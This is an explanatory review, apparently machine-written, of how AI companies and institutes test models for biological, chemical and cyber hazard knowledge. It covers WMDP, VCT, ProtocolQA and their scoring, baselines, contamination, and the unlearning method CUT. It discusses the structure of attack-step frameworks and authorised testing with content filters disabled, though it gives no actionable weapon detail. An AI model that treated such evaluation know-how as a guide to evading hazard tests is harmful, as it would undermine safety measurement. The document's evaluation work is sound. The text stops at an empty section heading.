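# Whether Knowledge Tests Predict an AI Model's Ability to Carry Out Dangerous Tasks

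## What do these tests ask, and what would it mean for them to predict dangerous ability?

AI companies and government institutes test whether new large AI models could cause or assist serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests are called hazard evaluations, and many are written exams. The evaluator asks the model questions about pathogens, chemicals or software flaws, counts the correct answers and compares the score with human specialists' scores. The score matters for safety only if it predicts what the model can do outside the exam.

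Virology shows why that is hard to settle. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory work with viruses has gone wrong. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-4o matched the median virologist on questions in that person's own narrow field. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reported that OpenAI's later model o3 scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on a similar test about human pathogens. Their scores ranged from 48.3 to 61 per cent, against a reference score of 31 per cent for human experts.

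Yet nobody knew in 2025 whether a model with such a score could help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) still described the link as understudied. It reported a trial in which beginners with AI models completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners with the internet alone. Before that trial, Ho and Berg had concluded from the exams that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is "highly ambiguous".

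### Questions and tasks

Knowledge tests cover facts and procedures, but they don't check whether a model can complete a task. A factual question is about what is the case, such as which gas makes bread dough rise. A model can recall the answer, carbon dioxide, from stored text or look it up. A procedural question is about how to do something or why it failed, such as what a baker should change after dissolving yeast in boiling water and getting a flat, dense loaf. The model has to reason back from the flat loaf to the dead yeast, but it still produces only words. Task success means a checked result, so someone has to cut open the loaf and confirm that it rose, and even a perfect description of bread doesn't count.

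OpenAI has used procedural questions of this kind. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the questions introduce a gross error into a published laboratory protocol, describe the result of following the altered protocol, and ask how to fix it.

Questions and tasks differ in what the evaluator checks. If a model is given the task of writing a program, the evaluator checks whether the program runs and gives the right output. If it is asked how to write the program, the evaluator checks only its explanation. Tasks are not always harder, since many procedural questions are more difficult than a simple task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tests that require a model to execute something realistic, and prefers "capture the flag" contests, in which the entrant has to break into a practice system, to riddles about security.

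Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes four common forms of hazard evaluation. Multiple-choice questions and open questions marked by a person assess only the model's answers. Agentic tasks, which the model carries out itself over many steps with tools, and trials that measure how far people get with the model's help both assess results. The paper says that for multiple choice to count as evidence of danger, evaluators must "posit" that the dangerous capability correlates highly with the knowledge the model can convey. Evaluators cannot check this assumption with the exam alone.

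### What the model does alone, and what a person does with it

If a model can answer every baking question, there are two ways to test whether it can help produce a loaf of bread: connect it to a programmable kitchen, or let a first-time baker use it on a phone. These tests measure different abilities, and a score on the baking questions could predict one well and the other badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the same distinction for biology. Some evaluations examine whether a model can carry out steps independently, as opposed to knowing how, while controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have other resources.

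In those studies, uplift is how much better people do with the model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Suppose 40 of 100 novices (people with little or no training in the task) bake a decent loaf using recipe sites, and 45 of 100 do when they also have the model. The model may know everything about bread and still add only five loaves, because the recipe sites already held most of what the novices could use. A question score can't measure uplift because it covers only what the model knows, and uplift depends just as much on what people could have found and done without the model.

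Developers' rules cover both abilities, but at different levels for different dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets when the company must add safeguards, defines its "High" level for biology and chemistry as meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach the higher "Critical" level if, when connected to equipment, it completes the whole production cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model can reach "High" through automation, by carrying out an end-to-end attack on a reasonably well defended target without human help. A high exam score in biology therefore has to predict first how useful the model is to a beginner, while one in cybersecurity has to predict how well the model works by itself. These definitions may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI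 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts a separately measured outcome. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests for AI models, contrasts this with a test's internal quality. A team can correct every faulty question and still not know whether the score predicts anything beyond the test.

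Saying that a score "predicts" danger can mean at least three things: that it ranks models in the right order, that it marks the point where danger begins, or that it gives the amount of success to expect. An example with five models and invented numbers shows how these claims differ. The last column shows what an evaluator would have forecast for each model by fitting a straight line to the weaker models' results and extending it.

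| Model (invented) | Score on questions | Success at tasks | Forecast from weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2% | – |
| B | 65 | 5% | – |
| C | 80 | 6% | 8% |
| D | 88 | 30% | 7% |
| E | 92 | 70% | 23% |

The exam ranks the five models perfectly, since each model with a higher score also succeeds more often. An evaluator with time to examine only one model closely would correctly pick E. But a correct ranking is a modest achievement, because stronger models tend to be better at many things. An exam on medieval history might well have put these five in the same order. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* therefore also examines incremental validity, which is whether a score adds information beyond general measures of capability. A virology exam that only re-measures general ability may rank models correctly without adding any information specific to virology.

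A developer deciding on safeguards instead needs a score at which danger begins. Suppose the developer sets the cutoff at 80. The exam then flags C, which succeeds at only 6 per cent of the tasks. Raising the cutoff to 90 clears C, but it also clears D, which succeeds at 30 per cent. If "dangerous" means succeeding at a quarter of the tasks, any cutoff from 81 to 88 sorts all five models correctly, but finding that range requires the models' task success rates, not just their exam scores. The range also changes with the definition of "dangerous". If it means succeeding at half the tasks, the cutoff belongs between D and E, whose scores are four points apart, and the standard error of a score near 90 on a 100-question exam is about three points.

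OpenAI's automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", performance levels that the company sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that the capability is absent and recommend no further action. A badly placed cutoff can therefore end an inquiry that should have continued. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* requires, at a minimum, that people can easily understand how a test's difficulty relates to the capability threshold in question. The invented exam would not meet that standard until someone had measured the tasks.

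Forecasting how often a model will succeed is the most demanding use of a score. Between A and C, the score rises by 30 points and the success rate by four, whereas between D and E, the score rises by four points and the success rate by 40. The straight line gives a tolerable forecast for C but then underestimates success, which is the dangerous kind of error. It forecasts 7 per cent for D, which achieves 30 per cent, and 23 per cent for E, which achieves 70 per cent. A bend like this can arise simply because a job has many steps. If all 20 steps of a job must go right and mistakes are independent, a worker who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 12 per cent of jobs, and one who gets each right 98 per cent of the time finishes about 67 per cent.

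*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that a safe substitute task should predict results on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 before anyone extends the findings to less similar tasks. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, and "out-of-sample" means that the evaluator makes the prediction without having seen the outcome. A line fitted to all five invented models accounts for 57 per cent of the variation in their success. When the evaluator predicts each model from a line fitted to the other four, the figure drops to about 9 per cent, hardly better than guessing the average. Safety decisions always require out-of-sample predictions, since they concern a new model that is often stronger than any already tested.

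All three claims require the evaluator to test the same models on both questions and tasks. Comparing one exam with another is not enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that researchers have validated few if any benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, so two exams may agree while neither measures what it is named for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of educational testing to AI, treats every conclusion from a score as an inference with its own conditions. The conditions are well established for the usual inference, from a sample of questions to unseen questions of the same kind. Inferring from answers about baking that a model can bake a loaf requires further conditions, which someone has to defend.

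### Why evaluators ask questions at all

Question sets are popular despite these uncertainties. Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that automatically marked questions made up around 40 per cent of the biological risk evaluations that Anthropic reported for its latest models, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In their view, developers use such tests because no others allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies.

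The other main reason for using knowledge tests is that they are cheaper and faster than experiments with people. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam in moments, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls experiments with people "expensive and methodologically challenging". The trial by Hong and colleagues kept a laboratory open for eight weeks, and developers released two new models before it ended. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company uses automated tests because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its evaluations have to keep up. The company reserves wet lab studies, in which people handle physical samples, for occasional deeper checks.

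There is also a reasonable argument that question-based tests should predict performance on practical tasks. *PACE* (2026) observes that repairing software as an agent takes planning, code generation and verification, all of which cheaper tests without tools already measure. If these skills predict performance on the whole task, a well-chosen set of questions could replace an expensive agentic test. The opposing intuition, that answering questions is too different from doing the job, is at least as strong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor on professional exams for AI: "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. Neither position settles whether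 a particular exam predicts performance on a particular task, so measuring both is valuable.

Those measurements are substitutes too, because evaluators cannot ask amateurs to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges. The volunteers in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) made bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The study calls this only a "reasonable proxy" for procedures that a malicious person might find useful.

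Ho and Berg warn that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift if its task is too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to obtain. It may also understate uplift because it ends after some weeks, while a determined attacker could persist for much longer. Even an exam that perfectly predicted the trial's results would not measure how much the trial differs from a real attempt.

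## How are the question sets built and scored?

Ho and Berg found that, among question sets with publicly described designs, developers most often used WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to test for biological danger in 2025. WMDP covers hazardous facts, LAB-Bench covers general laboratory research, and VCT covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. They differ in how people wrote the questions and how a program marks the answers. The marking matters when comparing scores, because 22 per cent on VCT is well above chance, while 25 per cent on WMDP is what random guessing would produce.

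### Facts that border on the dangerous

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, count 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The rest are about cybersecurity.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that the question set cost more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants first worked out, stage by stage, how someone might use a language model to prepare an attack. They then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

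Li and colleagues left the most dangerous knowledge out of the question set because the set is public and an attacker could study it. They sort knowledge into three levels and draw the questions from the middle one, which lies between general science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, and instructions for causing harm. Each question covers something a person would learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it. The team deleted any question that experts still considered sensitive. Two further experts judged each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

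Li and colleagues tested their proxy with 122 sensitive biology questions that they had withheld from the public set. They put these questions to two freely available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and they conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. But the test covered only two models and compared multiple-choice questions only with other multiple-choice questions. Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues trust a low score more than a high one, because a model that has the knowledge may still be unable to combine it into the steps that a weapon requires.

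WMDP is also meant to test "unlearning" methods, which alter a trained model so that it loses one area of knowledge and keeps the rest. Even a user who gets past the model's refusals should then get no useful information in that area. A method succeeds if the model's WMDP score falls to about 25 per cent, the result of guessing, while its score on a general exam hardly changes.

Li and colleagues proposed a method called CUT, which prompts the model once as a novice in a subject and once as an expert, and records the difference between its internal states. CUT then trains the model to shift in the novice's direction on hazardous text and penalizes any change on ordinary encyclopedia text. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while its score on the general exam fell from 58.5 to 57.0. The method also removed some harmless knowledge, including introductory virology. *Disentangling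 Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to measure how much hazardous knowledge has been removed, with Zephyr-7B as one of its two test models.

Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz, possibly because the team wanted a tool for unlearning more than a measure of practical laboratory knowledge.

### Errors planted in protocols

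FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, designed LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark) to test whether models could be useful research assistants, not to assess danger. The multiple-choice questions cover skills such as reading figures, working with biological sequences and designing experiments.

ProtocolQA, with 108 questions, is the part closest to laboratory practice. Like OpenAI's questions about altered protocols, each one presents a published laboratory procedure with one serious error added, and the model must identify the correction. For a similar question about cooking, a writer could cut the sugar in a jam recipe to a tenth, report that the jam stayed runny and list several remedies.

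Planting errors in a protocol is an easy way to write questions with dependable answers, since the original shows what each altered step should have been. Ho and Berg doubt that it produces realistic questions. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble the mistakes people make, and a would-be attacker could look up the correct protocol and compare the two instead of diagnosing the error.

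The list of remedies makes the questions even easier, because it narrows the search to a few candidates. BioLP-bench gives no list. The model reads a laboratory protocol that contains a mistake and has to find the mistake and explain the correction in its own words. A second language model then marks the answer. The set is less varied than its 800 samples suggest, because they come from only 11 protocols, and a model that understands one protocol well has an advantage on about seventy samples.

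Krishna and colleagues tested two Amazon models, Nova Premier and the older Nova Pro, on WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. The models scored nearly the same on WMDP, which tests factual knowledge, but differed more on the other two. Nova Premier scored 84 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and 66 per cent on its chemistry questions, two and three points higher than Nova Pro. It scored 48 per cent on ProtocolQA, against Nova Pro's 34, and 23 per cent on BioLP-bench, against 10. With only 108 questions, the 14-point lead on ProtocolQA is about twice its standard error, so chance alone probably does not explain it.

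Both models scored about 25 points lower on BioLP-bench than on ProtocolQA. Part of the drop probably comes from BioLP-bench's lack of answer options, although the two sets also differ in their protocols and scoring.

### Trouble in the virology laboratory

Experiments often fail for reasons that no protocol mentions, so researchers also rely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned through practice or demonstration. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes VCT as an attempt to test the tacit knowledge that virologists share in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

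Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and they averaged almost six years. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, without either group knowing who the other was. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with web search and dropped those they could answer.

That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The remaining techniques are standard and have everyday uses in beneficial research, and SecureBio points out that VCT doesn't measure hazardousness as such.

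The search filter shows only that a non-expert could not find the answer online in the time allowed, so the answer may still have been written down somewhere. SecureBio suspects that models do well because they have combined scattered remarks from papers, online forums and patents. If so, some of the knowledge that virologists regard as tacit was already in writing, but spread across too many sources for one person to collect.

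SecureBio has since modelled two text-only tests on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with a few groups of viruses that experts considered especially open to misuse. A model that did well on the first test and badly on the second would be a competent adviser on general laboratory methods but not on work with these high-risk viruses.

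World Class Bio, another SecureBio set, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model answers in free text, and a marker checks this against a list of points the answer must and must not contain.

### How the marking changes a score

On WMDP, the marking program doesn't read an explanation. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the answer. A model that knows nothing therefore still gets about 25 per cent. If a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is

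*p* + (1 − *p*)/4.

By this formula, Nova Premier's score of 84 per cent in biology corresponds to knowing about 79 per cent of the answers, and its 66 per cent in chemistry to knowing about 55 per cent. The true shares may be lower, because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the right answer.

Guessing is much less likely to succeed on VCT and the two tests modelled on it. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). In a baking version, a question might show a photograph of a collapsed loaf with six statements about the cause and the remedy. A baker who judged five of them correctly and one wrongly would get no credit.

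Someone who marks statements true or false at random has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of getting all *k* right, which is 1 in 16 for four statements and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Adding statements also lowers the chance of a fully correct answer for people who know a lot, because their chances of getting each statement right are multiplied together. The table gives the chance of a fully correct answer if mistakes on different statements are independent.

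| Statements in the question | Marked at random | 80% of statements judged correctly | 90% of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 41% | 66% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 17% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

The most quoted VCT scores are the virologists' average of 22.1 per cent and the 43.8 per cent that OpenAI's o3 achieved in 2025. If every question had six statements and all six had to be judged correctly, these scores would correspond to judging about 78 per cent of statements correctly for the virologists and about 87 per cent for o3. These figures are rough because real questions vary in length and mistakes tend to cluster. Still, a score twice as high need not mean twice the knowledge, and a virologist who averages 22 per cent is still right about most statements.

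Refusals also complicate scoring, because many models decline questions that look dangerous. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers seven of the other ten correctly. It scores 7 per cent if refusals count as failures and 70 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. The higher score covers only ten questions, which may be easier or less dangerous than the rest.

The example is close to a real case. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, only two models did better on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and only when SecureBio excluded the questions they refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90 per cent of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 35 per cent. A hazard evaluation is meant to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, so SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The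 model refused none of the VCT questions.

### What it means to beat an expert

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. For VCT, each virologist received questions from the specialities they had named, which favoured the experts. But the time limit and the restrictions on help held them back. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

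SecureBio then compared each virologist with the models on that person's own questions, and o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist.

These results show that a model gives better answers than a specialist who works alone for half an hour. They don't show that it outperforms a laboratory, because the baseline doesn't include consulting colleagues or repeating experiments. In SecureBio's own account of a virologist's training, people with a failed experiment show pictures of it to several colleagues before deciding what to do. They can also run the experiment again with one thing changed, which may settle within a week a question that they couldn't resolve by thinking about it for 30 minutes.

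The comparison is more relevant to someone who has no specialist to ask. Even half an hour of an expert's attention would help that person a lot, and a model can give advice of that standard at any time. The comparison does not measure whether the person can act on the advice. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on VCT whether a model that matched them on such questions would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using language models at work.

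The answer key also affects the comparison. A correct answer on VCT is what a few virologists agreed on, so an individual expert can lose marks by disagreeing with colleagues. SecureBio attributes the low human average to single experts often missing the consensus, which models are good at finding because they have learned from the writing of the whole field. This is plausible, but it assumes the consensus is right, and SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key.

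Percentiles compare a model only with the experts who took the same test. SecureBio places GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" on VCT, which means that it outscored all of those experts. Experts often answer only part of a set, and on World Class Bio one answered just two questions.

### Starting from the steps of an attack

All these sets produce an average score over many separate questions. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argue that such an average can hide a dangerous capability. A model might look weak because it fails three-quarters of the questions, yet still answer the quarter that together explain how to complete one dangerous task. Conversely, if 20 questions all depend on one underlying ability, a small improvement in that ability is counted 20 times and looks like a broad advance.

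Their framework therefore starts with the attack and works down to the question through five levels: category, element, task, query and prompt. In baking, the category might be making the dough, an element might be preparing the yeast, and a task might be choosing the water temperature. The query is what the baker needs to find out, such as how hot the water can be before it kills the yeast, and the prompt is the exact wording the evaluator gives the model. Because every prompt belongs to a task, an evaluator can report which steps a model would help with.

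The framework also includes steps that need no biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, and it allows for different kinds of attacker. A small group of extremists would ask more basic questions than a state weapons programme. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP pays too little attention to such low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help.

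The framework so far covers only bacterial threats, and the 2025 paper describes the structure for generating questions, not a finished test with scores. The framework also depends on whether its list of steps is right. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody who designs such benchmarks has ever planned a biological attack, so the designers have to reason from past cases.

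Nemesys Insights, the firm where Ackerman and several of his co-authors work, also tested Nova Premier for Amazon. Krishna and colleagues report that the firm gave the model 120 biology prompts and that three experts scored each response from 0 to 10. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. A multiple-choice test could not have shown this difference, because picking an option doesn't require a model to supply the other information a user needs.

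### Current scores and saturation

The highest VCT score from SecureBio's own testing in 2026 is about 54 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives this figure for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as agents. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a higher score of 61 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking on its *Virology Capabilities Test* page. But the page lists no other model and describes VCT as a text benchmark, although more than two-thirds of the questions contain an image. The 61 per cent may well come from the text questions alone, in which case it isn't comparable with SecureBio's figure.

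| Question set | What the model has to give | Score from blind guessing | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | One of four options | 25% | 84% (Nova Premier, 2025) |
| WMDP, chemistry | One of four options | 25% | 66% (Nova Premier, 2025) |
| ProtocolQA | One option | Depends on the number of options | 48% (Nova Premier, 2025) |
| BioLP-bench | A written correction | Near zero | 23% (Nova Premier, 2025) |
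| Virology Capabilities Test | All the true statements | 0.1 to 6.25% | about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | All the true statements | 0.1 to 6.25% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | All the true statements | 0.1 to 6.25% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| World Class Bio | A written answer | Near zero | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |

Small differences between such scores mean little. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3. A margin that narrow almost certainly reflects repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of 322 similar questions could easily move the score by three points. Scores can also differ between versions of a model. On World Class Bio, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent in April, while SecureBio's later report puts GPT-5.5 about nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol, or at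 about 59 per cent.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated and that VCT was not. Nova Premier scored 48 per cent on ProtocolQA the same year, which is consistent with their judgement because saturation depends on the best models' scores. A saturated test can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not show which of two strong models knows more or whether a new model improves on them.

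Models can still improve on VCT, but their progress has slowed. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a best score of 35 per cent for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 44 per cent for o3 four months later. The next ten-point gain took 14 months, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 48 per cent partway through, in November 2025. The remaining questions may be harder, or some may have disputed answers that no model can be expected to match. If some answers are disputed, the highest achievable score is below 100 per cent, and VCT is closer to saturation than the scores suggest.

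VCT can no longer show how much models improve relative to human experts, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both outscored every virologist tested. SecureBio's other three sets have the same limit, since GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all of them. Further gains show that a model agrees more often with the answer key, but there is no higher human score to compare them with.

Developers still use the older sets. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 has sections on WMDP and LAB-Bench as well as VCT. WMDP's saturation is an advantage for unlearning research, where the goal is to lower a model's score, because a model that starts near the top has the most knowledge to remove.

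## Does a correct answer show usable knowledge, and a wrong one its absence?

Counting correct answers can overstate or understate a model's usable knowledge. A model may get a question right because the options contain clues or because it saw the question in training, and the answer marked correct may not work in a laboratory. A model may also know an answer but lose the mark because it refused to give it, or because the evaluator gave it no internet access.

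### Right answers without the knowledge

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the correct answer. Suppose a baking question has the options "nothing", "it freezes", "it turns into sugar" and "the heat kills most of the yeast, so the dough barely rises". Someone who has never baked and can't see the question would still pick the last option, because the writer obviously put more work into it.

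*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a check for such clues in WMDP, the public set of four-option questions on hazardous knowledge. The team gave three models the answer options for the 1,273 biology questions without the questions themselves. All three models picked the correct option for 405 questions, or 31.8 per cent.

Luck explains only part of this. Three models guessing independently would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20. Models often share habits, such as preferring the longest option, so their guesses may coincide. But even if the three always guessed alike, they would all be right on only about 318. Depending on how often their guesses coincided, the options revealed between about 115 and 390 answers. Some of these successes may still reflect knowledge, because if only one of four options is a true statement about a virus, a model that knows about the virus can pick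 it without seeing the question.

Removing the 405 questions leaves 868, which *Deep Ignorance* calls the "robust" subset. Models scored substantially lower on these than on the ones removed. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were sorted, since the team removed ones that models had already answered correctly, some by luck and some from clues.

Shortcuts matter little for a strong model but a lot for a weak one. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 84 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Even if it got all 405 shortcut questions right, it must also have answered more than three-quarters of the other 868 correctly. A model with no knowledge of biology that used every clue would get the 405 right and a quarter of the rest by guessing, for a score of 49 per cent. Unlearning research treats a fall to about 25 per cent as success, so an evaluator who saw a score of 40 per cent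 could wrongly conclude that hazardous knowledge remains when the model is only using clues and guessing.

Evaluators can remove these clues by showing no options. In a fill-in version, they either have the model write the answer or measure the probability it assigns to the correct wording. A fill-in score may be too low if the model would phrase the same answer differently.

Without answer options, a model also has to think of a remedy rather than recognise one, as a person has to when an experiment fails. OpenAI runs an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which a model has to correct an error planted in a laboratory protocol. LABBench2, the successor to the suite that contains ProtocolQA, also has free-response tasks, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on scientists' real requests to AI agents.

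An open-ended format doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where WMDP and its answer key are public. A model that has memorised the key will do well on those questions without doing any better on others.

The usual way to check for memorised answers is to write new questions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model in autumn 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain its lead, although they may still have contributed to the perfect score.

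Another precaution is to use material that was never online. For TroubleshootingBench, described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions about each of 52 procedures. Every question introduced a realistic mistake and described the failure that followed. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4 per cent.

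None of the models that OpenAI tested in 2025 reached that threshold. The best was o3, which had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on VCT. The unpublished procedures may explain part of the difference. The format may too, because TroubleshootingBench requires a written answer, while VCT offers statements to choose from. The threshold is also uncertain, because with 12 experts the 80th percentile depends on the scores of three or four of them.

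### Whether the marked answer works

Ho and Berg object that ProtocolQA's errors are artificial and that a real attacker could look up the original protocol, which serves as the answer key. Finding a planted error may take skill, but an attacker could often do without that skill. Faults are harder to diagnose when someone has followed the protocol, because rereading it won't reveal the cause.

Other tests use expert opinion as the answer key. VCT's answers are what a few virologists agreed on, while on TroubleshootingBench the scientist who planted the mistake also described its effect. OpenAI's LifeSciBench, a test of life-science research tasks, relies on expert judgement on a larger scale. OpenAI lists 750 tasks, 173 contributing scientists, 453 reviewers and 19,020 marking criteria, about 25 per task. That many reviewers should catch one scientist's slip, but they may miss a mistake the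 whole field shares, and a model that gave the right answer would then lose the mark.

One alternative is to look at what scientists do in their own experiments. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, used records from Benchling, a platform where scientists plan and document laboratory work. They compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted for new experiments. They used the differences to draft questions, worded as a scientist might ask them, and lists of points that a good answer should cover. At least two reviewers with PhDs and laboratory experience rated each task, and 149 tasks passed.

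Answers earn marks for including the other adjustments that a change requires. Suppose a baker halved a recipe, switched to a smaller tin and shortened the baking time. The question would be how to halve the recipe, and an answer that left out the tin would lose marks. A marking model scores each point 0, 1 or 2, and important points carry more weight.

This answer key records what a scientist changed in practice, but not whether the change helped. The scientist may have chosen badly, or a different change might have worked as well. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that *BenchBench-Protocol* doesn't measure whether models improve results in the lab. *K-Bench* describes the design as giving up a clean answer key in exchange for closeness to real work.

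Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent, and the other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. No human experts took the test, so the scores can't be compared with a specialist's. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, so models might do better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work.

Sivakumar and colleagues looked informally at the failures and found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. The models did worse when a task required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. The answer key for such tasks also depends most on one scientist's judgement, so some of the lost marks may reflect reasonable disagreement.

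OpenAI's Bio-Probe uses experimental results as its answer key, so the key doesn't depend on what experts expected to happen. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the design from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The company collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the results publicly. The model is given a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It is unlikely to have memorised the results because they are unpublished.

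A common way to score such estimates is the squared error,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the model's probability and *o* is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 90 per cent gives an error of 0.01 when the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0.81 when it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. A model therefore does badly if it is confident without good reason, which a count of correct answers would not show.

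Bio-Probe's weakness is that it is small. If a model predicted 14 of 21 outcomes correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 45 to 83 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The test also covers a narrower ability than its answer key might suggest. OpenAI uses it to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test, and a model could be good at that without being able to fix a failed procedure. Experimental results can also mislead, since a mistake in running an experiment may keep it from supporting a true hypothesis.

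### Wrong answers despite the knowledge

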